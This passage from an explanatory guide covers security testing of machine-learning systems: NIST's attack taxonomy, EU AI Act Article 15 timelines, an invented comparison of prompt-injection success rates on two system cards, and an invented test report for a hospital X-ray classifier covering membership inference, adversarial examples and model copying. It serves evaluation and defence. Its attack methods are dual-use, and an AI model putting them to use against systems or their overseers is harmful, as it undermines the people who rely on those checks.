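| Membership inference | Membership inference, NISTAML.033 | "confidentiality attacks" |
| Training-data extraction from a predictive model | Reconstruction, NISTAML.032 | "confidentiality attacks" |
| Copying a model | Model extraction, NISTAML.031 | Not named |
| Prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015 | Not named |

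In June 2025 NIST announced an error on the first page of this index, so anyone citing an identifier from Vassilev and colleagues should check the correction. The index lists model extraction as a privacy attack on predictive systems but doesn't list it for generative ones. A developer who used the generative list as a checklist could therefore fail to test whether a language model can be copied.

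NIST's guidance is voluntary and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. Vassilev and colleagues call designing defences an "ad hoc and fallible process", because many tasks have no learning algorithm with proven security. They recommend that people who propose a defence also try to break it, and measure its accuracy, robustness and other properties together. Suppose one defence gives the hospital 92% ordinary accuracy and 70% robust accuracy, while another gives 88% and 78%. Neither is better on both measures, so the hospital has to decide which errors matter more.

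They advise assuming that some prompt injection attacks will succeed whenever a model reads untrusted material. Developers can limit the damage by giving different models different permissions, or by letting a model reach untrusted material only through a narrow interface.

Vassilev and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. They accept that testing can raise the effort an attack requires, and the prompt may be too hard for most attackers to find, so testing is still useful. But the result supports their view that developers of models with dangerous abilities need other protections as well.

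### What Article 15 requires, and when

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of systems the law classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, these include most medical software that needs approval from an outside body, such as diagnostic imaging software. The hypothetical hospital's classifier would probably count as high-risk if the hospital offered it in the EU.

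The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page calls for an "appropriate" level of each property. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks. An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, mentions membership inference by name. Article 15 doesn't specify an attack to run, a number of attempts or a pass mark:

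| Provision | What it asks for | Does it specify a test? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15, paragraph 1 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | No, only a goal |
| Article 15, paragraph 2 | The Commission should encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring | No, only their development |
| Article 15, paragraph 3 | The instructions must state the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it | No, it requires disclosure |
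| Article 15, paragraph 5 | Resistance to attacks, with suitable technical measures | No, only a goal |
| NIST guidance | Designers should attack their own defences and measure several properties together | It recommends a method but sets no pass mark |

A hospital could satisfy paragraph 3 by reporting 92% accuracy on ordinary X-rays, because that paragraph doesn't mention accuracy under attack.

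A European standard in preparation, prEN 18282, may be more specific. According to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the entry for the draft at Germany's standards institute, DIN, the standard will provide objective criteria for deciding whether a protective measure achieves its goal. DIN listed the draft as open for public comment until 15 July 2026. Until a final version exists, developers have to choose the tests and justify their choice.

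Article 15 doesn't yet apply. The European Union postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives medical devices as an example of these products. The requirements cover a system put on the market before its date only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the hospital launched its classifier in 2027 and didn't significantly change the design, Article 15 might not apply to it for years.

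The requirements for medical software could still change. Taylor Wessing reports that in December 2025 the Commission proposed making the medical-device rules the main framework, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent.

### Comparing two system cards

A system card is a developer's published account of a model's abilities, risks and test results. Two cards can both give an attack success rate for prompt injection and mean quite different things. Both of these are invented:

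| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A fixed collection of 1,000 malicious emails | 20 specialists who know the defence |
| Attempts per task | 1 | Up to 10 |
| Adaptivity | None | Attackers see each result and revise the attack |
| Attack success rate | 1% of tasks | 20% of tasks |
| False alarms | Not reported | The defence blocks 2% of harmless emails |
| Outside check | None | An outside team repeated 100 tasks |

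A's assistant looks 20 times as secure. But if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed on about 10% of tasks, and skilled attackers who learn from their failures could easily account for the rest of the gap. A's assistant might also block too many harmless emails to be useful. The cards don't show which assistant is more secure. To find out, an outside team would have to attack both with the same tasks, effort and number of attempts.

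Such a team may still be at a disadvantage to the developers' own staff. Rando and colleagues note that outside researchers often can't see the intermediate steps an agent takes, which makes it harder to improve a failed attack. An outside check is more informative if the developer provides records of these steps.

### A completed report for the invented hospital

All the details and results below are invented. They concern the classifier after adversarial training.

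**Chest X-ray classifier, version 2.1: security and privacy test**

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Tested system | The 8-bit version served to customers, from 1 June to 11 September 2026 |
| Attacker | One customer account, 100,000 queries, all class probabilities, 50,000 other labelled X-rays, three months of an expert's time and one graphics processor; knows the architecture, training code and defences |
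| Testers | An outside team paid by the hospital, with the parameters, the training records and a private copy of the system |
| Check on the live service | 200 altered X-rays received the same diagnoses as on the private copy; 50 reference X-rays gave unchanged probabilities throughout |

| Claim | Strongest attack | Result | Control | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker can identify at most 1% of training X-rays while wrongly accusing at most 0.1% of others | LiRA and RMIA combined, with 25 shadow models | Identified 160 of 10,000 training X-rays (1.6%) and wrongly accused 4 of 10,000 others (0.04%) | Without the model's answers, no better than guessing | Refuted |
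| At least 80% of diagnoses stay correct when each pixel changes by at most 4/255 | PGD on a copy, followed by Square Attack | 821 of 1,000 correct (82.1%) | 12 of 1,000 correct without the defence | Not refuted, but the 95% margin of error runs from 79.7% to 84.5% |
| No copy agrees on more than 95% of new X-rays | Distillation with 100,000 queries | Agreed on 4,705 of 5,000 (94.1%) | 93.0% without using the interface | Not refuted |

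Other findings:

- Under attack, the classifier was right on 142 of 200 X-rays with pneumonia (71%) and 679 of 800 without it (85%).
- An attacker who also had the parameters could reduce overall robust accuracy to 77.4%, so the manipulation claim depends on keeping them secret.
- Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.0% to 90.4%. Membership inference had found 0.6% of training X-rays in the previous version.

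The hospital has withdrawn its privacy claim and informed its customers. It will test the next version before release.

What these tests do not show:

- They don't show how exposed the most vulnerable patient is. A test with mislabelled canaries would need 64 more models, or about 235 days on one graphics processor.
- They don't cover cropped X-rays, larger edits or another patient's X-ray submitted under a false name.
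- They don't cover attackers with several accounts or more than 100,000 queries.
- The testers didn't try to reconstruct training images or poison the training data.
- The two claims that survived may still fail against a better attack, and none of the results apply to later versions.
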